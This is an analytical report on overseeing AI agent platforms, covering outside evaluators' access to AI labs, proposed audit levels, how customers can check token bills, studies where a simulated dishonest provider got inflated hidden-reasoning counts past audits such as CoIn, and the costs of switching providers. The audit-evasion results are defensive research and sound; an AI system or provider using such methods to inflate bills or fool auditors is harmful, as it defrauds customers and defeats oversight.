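Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer, employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope.

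| Arrangement | What reviewers can use | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten days of testing | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on research speed, November | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |
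| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic can no longer veto an embarrassing report from METR, which is a real improvement for the public. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's right to request delays may matter more than it seems, because if a laboratory replaces its models every few months, a report that arrives three months late may describe a system that few customers still use.

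Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

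METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to expel METR after a bad report, because people would ask why. But METR still lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't end its examinations because it dislikes the examiner, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to protect, but one that specialises in the most advanced models still needs the laboratories to give it access.

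The pool of reviewers is also small. METR works inside both laboratories, so if it has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at both. Larger firms can have conflicts of interest too. Accenture evaluates Anthropic, but according to The Next Web it also has an alliance with OpenAI to help deploy Frontier, which gives it an interest in a competitor's sales. After Enron, Congress worried about auditors who did too much other business with the companies they audited. A consulting firm that works across the AI industry could have that problem with several companies at once.

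### Proposals for frontier auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes fuller rules for such reviews of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems and the companies that develop them. It defines four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
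|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company statements, accepted largely at face value, and limited testing | Deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 per audit |
| 2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months | Faults in areas the auditors did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more per audit |
| 3 | Full access and years of continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
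| 4 | Checks designed to work even if the company tries hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 3 looks very difficult today, and level 4 looks infeasible. METR's October review, which relied on the company's own report, seems closest to level 1. Embedded staff could collect the direct evidence that level 2 requires.

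To protect independence, the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Auditors should also avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual warning line is 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may not work when there are only a few frontier companies to audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. A body modelled on the accounting oversight board would inspect the auditors.

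How to pay auditors is the least settled question. Brundage and colleagues want fees that never depend on the findings, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract or keep its access. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on money from the companies they audit, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The embedded arrangements have not gone as far as Gujarat did, because Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their own reviewers.

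Some contributors to the proposal also have an interest in it, because wider auditing requirements would create more work for organisations like theirs. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which OpenAI has since taken on as assessors. This is another reason for an oversight body that the auditors don't run, but it doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and people with experience of these reviews are well placed to write them.

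### What a laboratory review tells a customer

Even if an auditor gave Anthropic an excellent report, the manufacturer wouldn't know whether its own €10,000 payment limit works, because the limit may be part of a custom payment tool that the auditor never saw. A model that is safe at one company could also be dangerous at another that lets it edit supplier records.

METR's reviews also dealt with catastrophic misalignment and the speed of AI research, which are different concerns from a finance department's. A model that poses almost no risk of catastrophe can still pay a fake invoice. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system from one component. The audits they propose would cover computing systems and decision-making as well as models, but still those of the AI company.

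A laboratory review can still save customers a lot of work on the parts of the platform they share. An auditor inside the provider could check whether the session history misses events, who can change it, and how quickly staff investigate alerts. At level 2, the auditor would also confirm that the model it examined is the one the company deploys. Thousands of customers could use those findings, and few could afford a $1 million audit of their own or persuade a provider to allow it.

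The manufacturer would then need to test the parts specific to its own agent, such as its permissions, payment tool and approval rules, and check that the laboratory review covered the product it uses. It might learn little from a review of Claude on Anthropic's hosted platform if it reaches Claude through Amazon or runs it with its own harness. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions on which their findings depend, and that the findings should lapse when those conditions change. If Anthropic replaced the harness in March, the manufacturer would know that a February finding about the old one no longer applied, and could rerun its own tests before letting the agent pay anyone.

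## Can a customer check what it is charged?

The manufacturer can test its own payment tool before letting the agent pay anyone, but it can't run the same kind of test on the provider's usage counts. The provider counts usage on its own computers, and the customer never sees some of what it pays for.

### One night's bill

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Claude Managed Agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and handles 500 invoices in a night, calling the model twelve times for each. The first call contains 4,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and invoice text, and each later call resends everything so far and adds 400 new tokens. For each invoice, the model writes 1,200 visible tokens and 1,800 tokens of hidden reasoning. These quantities are invented, but the prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* in late November 2026.

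| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, which Anthropic also stores for reuse | 4.2 million tokens | $2.50 per million | $10.50 |
| Input reread from storage | 33 million tokens | $0.10 per million | $3.30 |
| Visible output | 0.6 million tokens | $10 per million | $6.00 |
| Hidden reasoning | 0.9 million tokens | $10 per million | $9.00 |
| Web searches to check suppliers | 100 | $10 per thousand | $1.00 |
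| Session running time | 10 hours | $0.08 per hour | $0.80 |
| **Total** | | | **$30.60** |

The storage is a cache, which saves Anthropic from processing the same text again. Without it, the input would cost $74.40 instead of $13.80. The standard cache keeps text for only five minutes after its last use. When the €48,000 steel payment waits until morning for approval, the next call has to store the conversation again, which costs 25 times as much as rereading it.

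The manufacturer pays no separate fee for a lookup in its own database, though the request and its result both count as tokens. The session fee applies only while the session is running, so the manufacturer isn't charged it while the steel invoice waits overnight. Alibaba Cloud bills similarly for its managed agents, charging CNY 0.5 per hour plus the cost of the model.

When a company other than the model provider sends the bill, it may not measure the usage itself. On Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, Anthropic counts the usage, converts it into units worth one cent each and reports the total to AWS every hour. AWS would bill the manufacturer for 3,060 units on a single line, based on Anthropic's count.

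### What the customer can't recompute

Anyone can check that 33 million tokens at 10 cents per million cost $3.30, but it is harder to check that there were 33 million tokens and that all of them qualified for the lower price.

Charges for hidden reasoning are the hardest to check. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, users of Claude 4 models see a summary of the reasoning but pay for all of it, so the billed output doesn't match the text they receive. Past bills are only a rough guide, because the model decides at each request whether to think at all, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. If an agent that processes invoices used $18 of reasoning on Tuesday instead of $9, that could mean the invoices were harder or the token count was wrong.

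Even when the customer can see the text, the number of tokens depends on how the model divided it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would receive the same word. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 repetitions of the word would cost $2 by the first count and $4 by the second.

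Token counts can also change for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's newer models use a tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) that produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. For example, a supplier list might be 10,000 tokens on Sonnet 4.6, and reading it would cost 3 cents at that model's input price of $3 per million tokens. On Sonnet 5.5, the same list would be about 13,000 tokens and cost 2.6 cents at $2 per million. Reading the list would therefore cost about 13% less, even though the price per token is a third lower.

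Anthropic discloses this change and says the new tokenizer helps its models perform better. Customers can count the same request under both models for free before they switch. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the result as an estimate, and the counter is Anthropic's own, so the count is more useful for budgeting than for disputing a bill.

### How much could a dishonest provider add?

A provider that charges by the token earns more by reporting more tokens, while the customer cares only about the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that competition could make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a lower price per token than an honest rival, win the rival's customers and recover the difference by overcounting.

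A simulation with small open models and 600 prompts from a public chatbot site measured how much a provider could overcharge. The provider had to publish the probability of each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. It could still overcharge by up to 11.2% on one Llama model when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, but by only 0.28% under the strictest setting tested. The overcharging also worked only at settings that make a model's writing more varied, which suit fiction better than routine documents such as invoices. Publishing probabilities would therefore help a lot with visible text, though providers may refuse because competitors could use the probabilities to learn about the model.

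Hidden reasoning leaves more room for cheating. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) called for audits of hidden operations, and some of the same researchers proposed a method called CoIn. In CoIn, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them in a Merkle tree. An outside auditor then samples blocks and uses software to score their coherence and their relevance to the answer.

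The tree would show whether the blocks were changed later, but not whether the model produced them while answering the question. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider and got false counts past CoIn and two other audits.

| Audit | What it checks | Largest average overcount that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether sampled blocks of hidden reasoning fit the answer | 1,469% |
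| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction based on the question and answer | 247%, if the provider supplies the auditor's training data |
| A statistical test from Artola Velasco's group | Whether counts for visible reasoning look right over many requests | 50.85% |

If the provider inflated the count by 1,469%, the manufacturer's $9 of reasoning would cost about $141. The manufacturer would surely notice a sudden jump of that size, but it might not notice if the provider had inflated the count by half from the first night. According to Hoque and colleagues, all three failures occur because the auditor has to rely on evidence that the provider supplies or can influence.

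### Has anyone been overcharged?

The experiments so far show what a dishonest provider could do. Evidence about real bills comes mostly from resellers, which offer several companies' models through one connection. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them. For GPT-4o, it compared each reseller's charge with its reported token counts multiplied by its published prices. The charges matched at eight resellers. One charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% ($11.09 instead of $6.81). The charge on the official API also matched, at $2.27. This check would catch a wrong price or faulty arithmetic, but a reseller that inflated its token counts could still pass.

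A reseller can also charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. To detect this, researchers send standard questions and compare the answers with the patterns of known models. Lin and colleagues recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers from the official API, but only 13% of those that one reseller sold as GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 connections tested at three unofficial resellers failed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through the official service but about 37% through these resellers.

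Such tests are probabilistic, and a mismatch could come from a configuration mistake. They are also less likely to detect a substitute when a reseller replaces the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses this by estimating how many test questions a customer needs and, in some cases, what share of requests went to the substitute.

A seller could also run the right model and count every token correctly, but secretly make the answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. It sends each of 20 questions twice, once as normal and once with a request for a longer answer. An honest service should write noticeably more the second time, whereas one that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. On four open models, the test detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with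 false alarms below 2%.

The test then flagged seven of 15 real third-party services. Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove any of them padded answers deliberately. All seven were among the 11 services selling newer models rather than the four selling the older GPT-4o mini, and six of them scored exactly at the threshold. Newer models might respond differently to a request for more detail, which could explain the flags without any padding. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help to settle this.

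None of these studies found Anthropic, OpenAI or Google inflating a bill. This is only mildly reassuring, because the studies would have had little chance of detecting inflated charges for hidden reasoning.

### Facebook's video figures

A seller's measurements can be wrong for years without any fraud. In September 2016, Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, leaving out everyone who stopped sooner.

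Suppose ten people start a video. Four leave after one second and six watch for ten seconds, for a total of 64 seconds. The true average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook's method divides the total by only the six longer views and gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. The advertising group Publicis told its clients that the real overstatement was probably 60–80%.

Facebook said the error had not affected its charges. But advertisers used such figures to decide where to spend their money, and they demanded outside measurement. In February 2017, Facebook agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, an industry body that checks audience figures. Some advertisers also sued, and Facebook settled for $40 million in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing.

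Advertisers could not find the error because Facebook held the viewing records. An auditor with those records could have found it by repeating one division. Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the auditor also has to establish that the model produced the tokens in the record. Still, the Facebook case suggests that large customers can force a seller to accept outside checks, even without proof that it has cheated.

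### Which remedies would help?

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Charging by character | The gain from splitting text into more tokens | Padding and invented reasoning |
| Committed token counts, as in CoIn | Later changes to the reasoning record | Reasoning that the model never produced |
| An independent meter in a secure enclave | False counts of visible text | Invented reasoning, unless the enclave also covers the model |
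| Sampling audits by an outside firm | Faults in the counting software and in the sampled bills | Cheating outside the sample |
| A spending cap that the deployer enforces | Costs above the cap | Overcharging below it |

Charging by character is the simplest change. If the agent's visible output averages four characters per token, $10 per million tokens equals $2.50 per million characters. Its 600,000 visible tokens would still cost $6, but splitting the same text into more tokens would no longer raise the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on characters remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split. The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so it would earn less on text with few characters per token, but it could set the price to keep its average margin. Customers still couldn't count the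 characters in hidden reasoning, and a provider would still earn more from longer answers.

Committed counts work better if the provider can't prepare for the audit. Hoque and colleagues found that the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28% when the auditor chose its scoring software only after the provider had committed to the reasoning. This makes cheating riskier, but the customer still pays for any fabricated block that passes.

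An enclave could count the tokens and sign a receipt for each request. This would settle the "Damascus" problem, because the receipt would cover the tokens the enclave had processed. But for hidden reasoning, the provider could feed the enclave invented text and get a valid receipt for it. Preventing this requires proof that the model computed the text. Hoque and colleagues discuss such proofs as a possible defence but don't build one. A common billing format such as FOCUS would make bills easier to compare, but it wouldn't verify the counts.

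For now, an outside audit of the provider's counting system looks like the most practical way to check charges for hidden reasoning. The auditor could compare a sample of bills with the original records inside the company, without showing the reasoning to customers or competitors. A provider determined to cheat might still fool the auditor, but the audit could find honest mistakes like Facebook's.

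The manufacturer can set a spending cap today without anyone's cooperation, which limits its loss from overcharging but doesn't reveal it. If the normal bill is $30.60 and the cap is $50, the bill could rise by 63% before the agent stopped. A cap based on the provider's reported usage also depends on the meter it is meant to guard against. If the manufacturer runs its own loop, it can limit the number of calls and the length of each response. At 6,000 calls and at most 1,000 output tokens per call, including reasoning, a correct charge for output could not exceed $60. A false meter could still report more, but the manufacturer would then have grounds to dispute the bill.

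The manufacturer should also track the cost of each completed invoice, about 6 cents here. Rerunning the same 20 test invoices every week would help show whether a change in cost came from the service or from the work. If the cost rose to 9 cents, the manufacturer wouldn't know whether the cause was a new tokenizer, longer reasoning or a false count, but it could ask the provider for an explanation or compare the price with another supplier's.

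## What makes it costly to leave a provider's platform?

A cheaper supplier helps the manufacturer only if the manufacturer can afford to move. Moving takes staff time to rewrite software, issue new credentials and test everything again. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes a product as having switching costs if a buyer purchases it repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. Lock-in is a state in which these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Farrell and Klemperer call lock-in "seldom absolute", so it is useful to ask how much better a rival must be for the customer to switch.

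### When it pays to move

A customer should leave if the gain from the new supplier exceeds the one-off cost of moving. Gains in later years count for less, because money next year is worth less than money now. Suppose the manufacturer looks three years ahead, expects to gain *G* a year and discounts future gains at a yearly rate *r*. If moving costs *C*, it should move when:

*G*/(1 + *r*) + *G*/(1 + *r*)² + *G*/(1 + *r*)³ > *C*

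At $30.60 a night, the invoice agent costs $11,169 a year. If a rival did the same work for 30% less, the manufacturer would save $3,351 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, three years of savings are worth about $8,300 today. The moving costs below are invented and assume that a day of staff time costs $600.

| Item to move | Work | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Adapt the tool requests and instructions, then rerun the test invoices | 7 | $4,200 |
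| Identities | Issue new credentials, cancel the old ones, and update the bank and order database | 4 | $2,400 |
| Policies | Rewrite the payment rules, get them approved and test them | 6 | $3,600 |
| Memory | Convert the agent's notes on suppliers and check them | 3 | $1,800 |
| Test suites | Rebuild the planted-invoice tests in a new tool | 3 | $1,800 |
| Past logs | Export them, check for gaps and keep them searchable | 4 | $2,400 |
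| **Total** | | **27** | **$16,200** |

If the manufacturer ran the loop and all the oversight itself, it would have to change only the model and would save about $4,100 overall by switching. If everything ran on the provider's platform, it would lose about $7,900 by switching. To break even, it would need a rival that was 15% cheaper in the first case and 58% cheaper in the second.

A company with ten times as many invoices would save about $83,000 over the three years and might not spend much more on the move. Lock-in can therefore be worse for small users, although large companies usually have more agents and systems to move.

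The old provider could use this advantage to charge more. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which a low price attracts customers and a higher one follows once leaving is expensive. In the simplest economic models, customers aren't harmed overall because sellers compete for them with early discounts that make up for the later prices. Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well, and that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them. A seller that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough to attract new customers, which should protect a manufacturer that pays the list price. A large customer that negotiates its own contract is less protected.

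### What a customer can take with it

Portability is the ability to move identities, policies and records to another supplier in a form that still works there. A log that the manufacturer can download but can't search isn't very portable.

*Bedrock in 2026* (3h4x, 2026) examines each layer of AWS's AgentCore and reports that models, tools and policy text can be moved to another platform, but stored credentials, memory and guardrails cannot. This is one pseudonymous engineer's assessment of one platform, though it agrees with other providers' documents on particular items.

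| Item | What can leave today | What stops working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions as text; on Bedrock, the customer can switch models by changing an ID | Tool requests and instructions written for one company's model |
| Tools | MCP servers, which agents on other platforms can also use | The settings of a managed gateway |
| Identities | A list of permissions, which the customer can copy by hand | Certificates and stored logins |
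| Policies | On AgentCore, rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language | AWS's enforcement software and its guardrails |
| Memory | On self-hosted platforms, whatever the customer already stores | On AgentCore, the service that stores and retrieves memories |
| Test suites | From OpenAI's Evals, tests that the customer converts for Promptfoo | The Evals dashboard and API |
| Past logs | Transcripts through an API, and traces in OpenTelemetry format | Links to names and records in the old provider's systems |

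Even switching models can take some work. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about stored prompts, one developer advised another to work out what a move to Google's Gemini would involve before deciding. The move would require a new software library, a different way of calling tools and retuned prompts.

Some of the least portable parts of a platform are also the hardest to replace. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks turn a company's written policy into logical rules and test the model's answers against them. 3h4x thinks the checks are worth the lock-in for regulated work, because the alternative is building a formal verification system. A customer may sensibly accept lock-in to get a control it couldn't build itself, provided it knows about the lock-in when it signs.

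### Why oversight can bind more tightly than the model

A replacement for the provider's oversight has to preserve earlier decisions and the evidence for them, whereas a replacement model only has to work from now on.

The rule that the agent may schedule payments of up to €10,000 takes seconds to copy to a new platform, but someone has to approve it again. The finance department approved that limit for a particular agent, with its own login and access to the order database. The new agent will have a different login and may have wider access. The bank may also need to authorise the new credential, and the manufacturer has to cancel the old one so that two agents can't both pay the same invoice.

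The same rule may also behave differently on another platform. "Ask before making changes" covers different tools by default on Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms, so a copied policy could leave a gap that neither company intended. The manufacturer should test a payment of €10,001, an altered bank account and a €12,000 invoice that the agent splits into two payments. Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026) similarly advised companies facing a forced migration to retest permissions, output checks and failure handling.

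Old records cause a longer-lasting problem. If a supplier disputes the €48,000 steel payment two years later, the manufacturer will need to show who approved it. An exported log may identify the approver only by an ID, which the old provider's systems could have matched to a name. The export is also weaker evidence once only the manufacturer holds it, unless an outside witness has kept a root code from before the move.

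Even customers who stay have to do some of this work. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. When a model is retired, its users have to test a replacement whether or not they change providers. If the manufacturer had to spend the $4,200 in either case, the extra cost of leaving would fall from $16,200 to $12,000. The best time to leave may therefore be when the provider retires a model the customer uses.

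### The retirement of the Assistants API

OpenAI forced a much larger change when it closed its Assistants API, a service for building agents whose settings and history stayed on OpenAI's servers. An "assistant" combined a model, instructions and tools, and a "thread" stored its messages with a user. In March 2025 OpenAI released a replacement, the Responses API, and announced that the old service would end in 2026. It gave customers formal notice in August 2025 and shut the service down on 26 August 2026.

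OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* matched each part of the old system with a replacement. Assistants became "prompts", which developers could create from existing assistants with a button in OpenAI's dashboard. Threads became "conversations", which can store tool calls as well as messages. Developers also had to rewrite the code that ran their agents, because their own software now had to manage the loop of tool calls and retries.

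Before the shutdown, OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for moving threads. It recommended starting new chats in the new system and copying old ones as needed, and published a sample script for copying them. The script copied text and linked images but not "run steps", the records of what an assistant did between messages. A customer that used the script as written would have lost the records most useful to an auditor.

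After 26 August, customers could no longer retrieve messages from OpenAI, and some had no copies of their own. The day after the shutdown, a user started a forum thread, *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), about a help bot that had stopped working. A former colleague had written its instructions in the dashboard years earlier, and nobody had saved them elsewhere. The bot's documents were still on OpenAI's servers, but every attempt to read the instructions failed. OpenAI's documentation chatbot had wrongly told the user that the instructions were still available.

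Another user in the thread complained that OpenAI had announced the end of the API but had never said it would delete customers' content. An OpenAI email that a customer posted in *Deprecation Notice* (2025) supports this complaint, as it gives the shutdown date and recommends migrating but doesn't mention deletion. The user who complained hadn't realised that their company still used the API, and recovered what they needed only because the company had sent traces to Langfuse, a separate monitoring tool. They suggested that OpenAI should have blocked the API a week before deleting anything, so that forgotten uses would fail while the data still existed. This seems an easy precaution for other providers to copy.

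The change also affected people who had never used OpenAI's API directly. OpenWidget, which makes chat tools for websites, dropped its assistant instead of migrating it. Its *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told users to export their chat history from OpenAI and recommended OpenWidget's own AI agent. Microsoft's cloud customers had to rewrite their agents too, and Microsoft Learn showed them how to search their logs for uses they might have forgotten.

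On 3 June 2026, twelve weeks before the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would also retire the prompts that had replaced assistants, so developers who had moved early would have to move again. Prompts would close on 30 November, as would Evals and Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents that OpenAI had launched only the previous October (OpenAI, *Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). Users could export their designs as code for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but had to check by hand that the agents still behaved properly, according to Effloow (2026). In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread about Agent Builder, a developer with several clients objected that running the backend themselves would make the tool uneconomic.

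Forum complaints can't show how many customers lost data, and satisfied customers have little reason to post. In *Assistants API beta deprecation*, one developer could no longer upload Word files after migrating, while another praised the new API's features. OpenAI gave a year's notice, which is reasonable for this kind of service.

OpenAI also did not use the retirement to trap customers. Its recommended replacements moved the instructions and the loop into customers' own code, and the developer who priced Gemini pointed out that this leaves OpenAI with nothing hosted to retire. Customers who had to rebuild their agents anyway could also switch suppliers with little extra work. The harm came from relying on a provider for the only copy of something, and a company that leaves its audit records on a managed platform is in the same position.

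### When the supplier ends the relationship

Some customers get less than a year's notice before a provider cuts off their access to its models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI code editor that SpaceX had acquired. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a shutoff on 12 November, about eleven weeks later, and said this was the longest notice its contract allowed.

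OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. But SpaceX is also a competitor, and Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Both motives could have played a part. Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor stood to lose that option because of a dispute between their suppliers. They could still buy the same models elsewhere, but any rules or records they kept in Cursor would not transfer automatically.

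A provider can also make an outside tool more expensive without banning it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that from 5 April 2026, Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions stopped covering the use of Claude through outside agent software such as OpenClaw. Subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay by the token, and received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. In May, Anthropic allowed outside tools again but gave them a separate monthly credit. Anthropic had a plausible reason, since agents use far more computing than people typing questions, but the change also favoured its own harness over its competitors'.

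Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described OpenAI trying to win over users affected by the limits. According to Farrell and Klemperer, switching costs tend to discourage sellers from pursuing each other's existing customers, so OpenAI's effort suggests these costs were still low for individual subscribers. They may be much higher for a company with years of approvals and logs.

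Sometimes a provider has little choice about cutting off access to its models. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic disabled some access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in response to a US export-control directive. A good relationship with Anthropic would not have protected a customer from losing access, but a customer that had already tested a second model might have been able to keep its agents running.

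### What makes leaving easier

Open protocols have made tools much easier to move. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it. It has been under the Linux Foundation since December 2025, so no single provider controls it. If the manufacturer connects its order database through MCP, an agent on another platform can use the same connection. 3h4x found that replacing AWS's gateway with a self-run MCP server would require no change to the agent's code. But MCP doesn't carry over the finance manager's approvals or the record of past payments, so it does little to make oversight easier to move.

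Customers can also run more of the agent themselves. OpenAI has open-sourced the Codex harness, and according to VentureBeat, its Agents SDK is also open source. A customer that runs either on its own machines doesn't depend on OpenAI to host the agent's loop. OpenAI also offers a hosted alternative, the Agents API, which according to its *Changelog* entered public beta in September 2026 with a managed Codex harness and gained scheduled tasks and automatic review in October. In automatic review, a model approves or denies some of an agent's requests for permission. A customer that relied on this feature would have to replace it after moving, even though the Codex harness is open source.

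Like Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI's Agents API lets customers run tools on their own machines. Both also work with outside sandbox suppliers, and Anthropic lists Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel among its options. A customer can switch between these suppliers without changing the model or the platform. The model provider still runs the agent loop, but the customer has less to move if it later leaves the platform.

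A customer can also leave a provider's platform and keep using its model. OpenAI's models have been available through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026, with an interface compatible with the Responses API, and Claude is available through three large clouds. The manufacturer could therefore move identity and logging off its model provider's platform while keeping the model it has already tested. It would avoid the $4,200 cost of changing models but would depend more on the cloud host.

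### What the surveys show about lock-in

Many companies already use several providers, which might suggest that they could easily leave any one of them. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) cites surveys of this by the venture capital firms a16z and Menlo Ventures, the Linux Foundation and the software company AvePoint. Stacklok argues for an open agent platform that works with any provider's models, so it has an interest in making lock-in look serious and avoidable.

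| Survey | Finding | Sample | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% a year earlier | Stacklok gives no size | Invests in AI companies |
| Menlo Ventures | 37% used five or more models | 495 US decision-makers | Invests in AI companies, including Anthropic |
| Linux Foundation | 63% used open models somewhere | Over 700 technology leaders in 41 countries | Promotes open-source software |
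| AvePoint | 47% said losing their main AI vendor would disrupt a key business function | Stacklok gives no size | Sells data-management software |

The first three findings show that companies buy from more than one source, but not that they can move an agent between them. A company might use Claude for invoices and GPT for customer service, and find both hard to replace. AvePoint's question comes closer to measuring dependence, but it concerns losing a supplier altogether, not choosing to leave one with time to prepare. Better evidence would show how many agents companies had moved between platforms, how long the moves took and which controls failed afterwards.

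Neutral gateways and control planes can reduce dependence on model providers, but leaving them also takes work. If the manufacturer writes its payment rules in a gateway vendor's private format, it will have to rewrite them if it switches vendors after a price increase. Stacklok itself concedes that providers can improve products faster when they design a model and its harness together, and that setting standards too early can hold back parts that are still changing.

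Its practical advice is useful for any provider's platform. Before signing, a customer should ask to export its agents, memory, tests and policies, get a written account of what leaving would involve, and then run the export. The manufacturer could try this with a copy of its invoice agent. If the €48,000 steel payment goes through on the second platform without waiting for the finance manager, the export has lost that control, even though the file may still appear to contain it.

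## What did concentration in cloud computing show?

Companies have relied on a few cloud providers for nearly two decades to run their systems and to supply much of the software that monitors those systems. That history includes a breach, a loss of logs, several outages and two competition cases, all relevant to agent platforms.

### The log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers whom several investigators linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and 503 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the US government's account of what happened.

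When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software made business email accept tokens signed with it too, so the hackers could forge tokens for almost any mailbox. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off, and it had no system to alert staff to old keys still in use.

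The State Department noticed the breach before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" to flag unusual entries in the log, and on 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

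Few, if any, of the other victims had paid for the log. US government investigators later concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in it, so customers on cheaper plans lacked the evidence that would have exposed the hackers.

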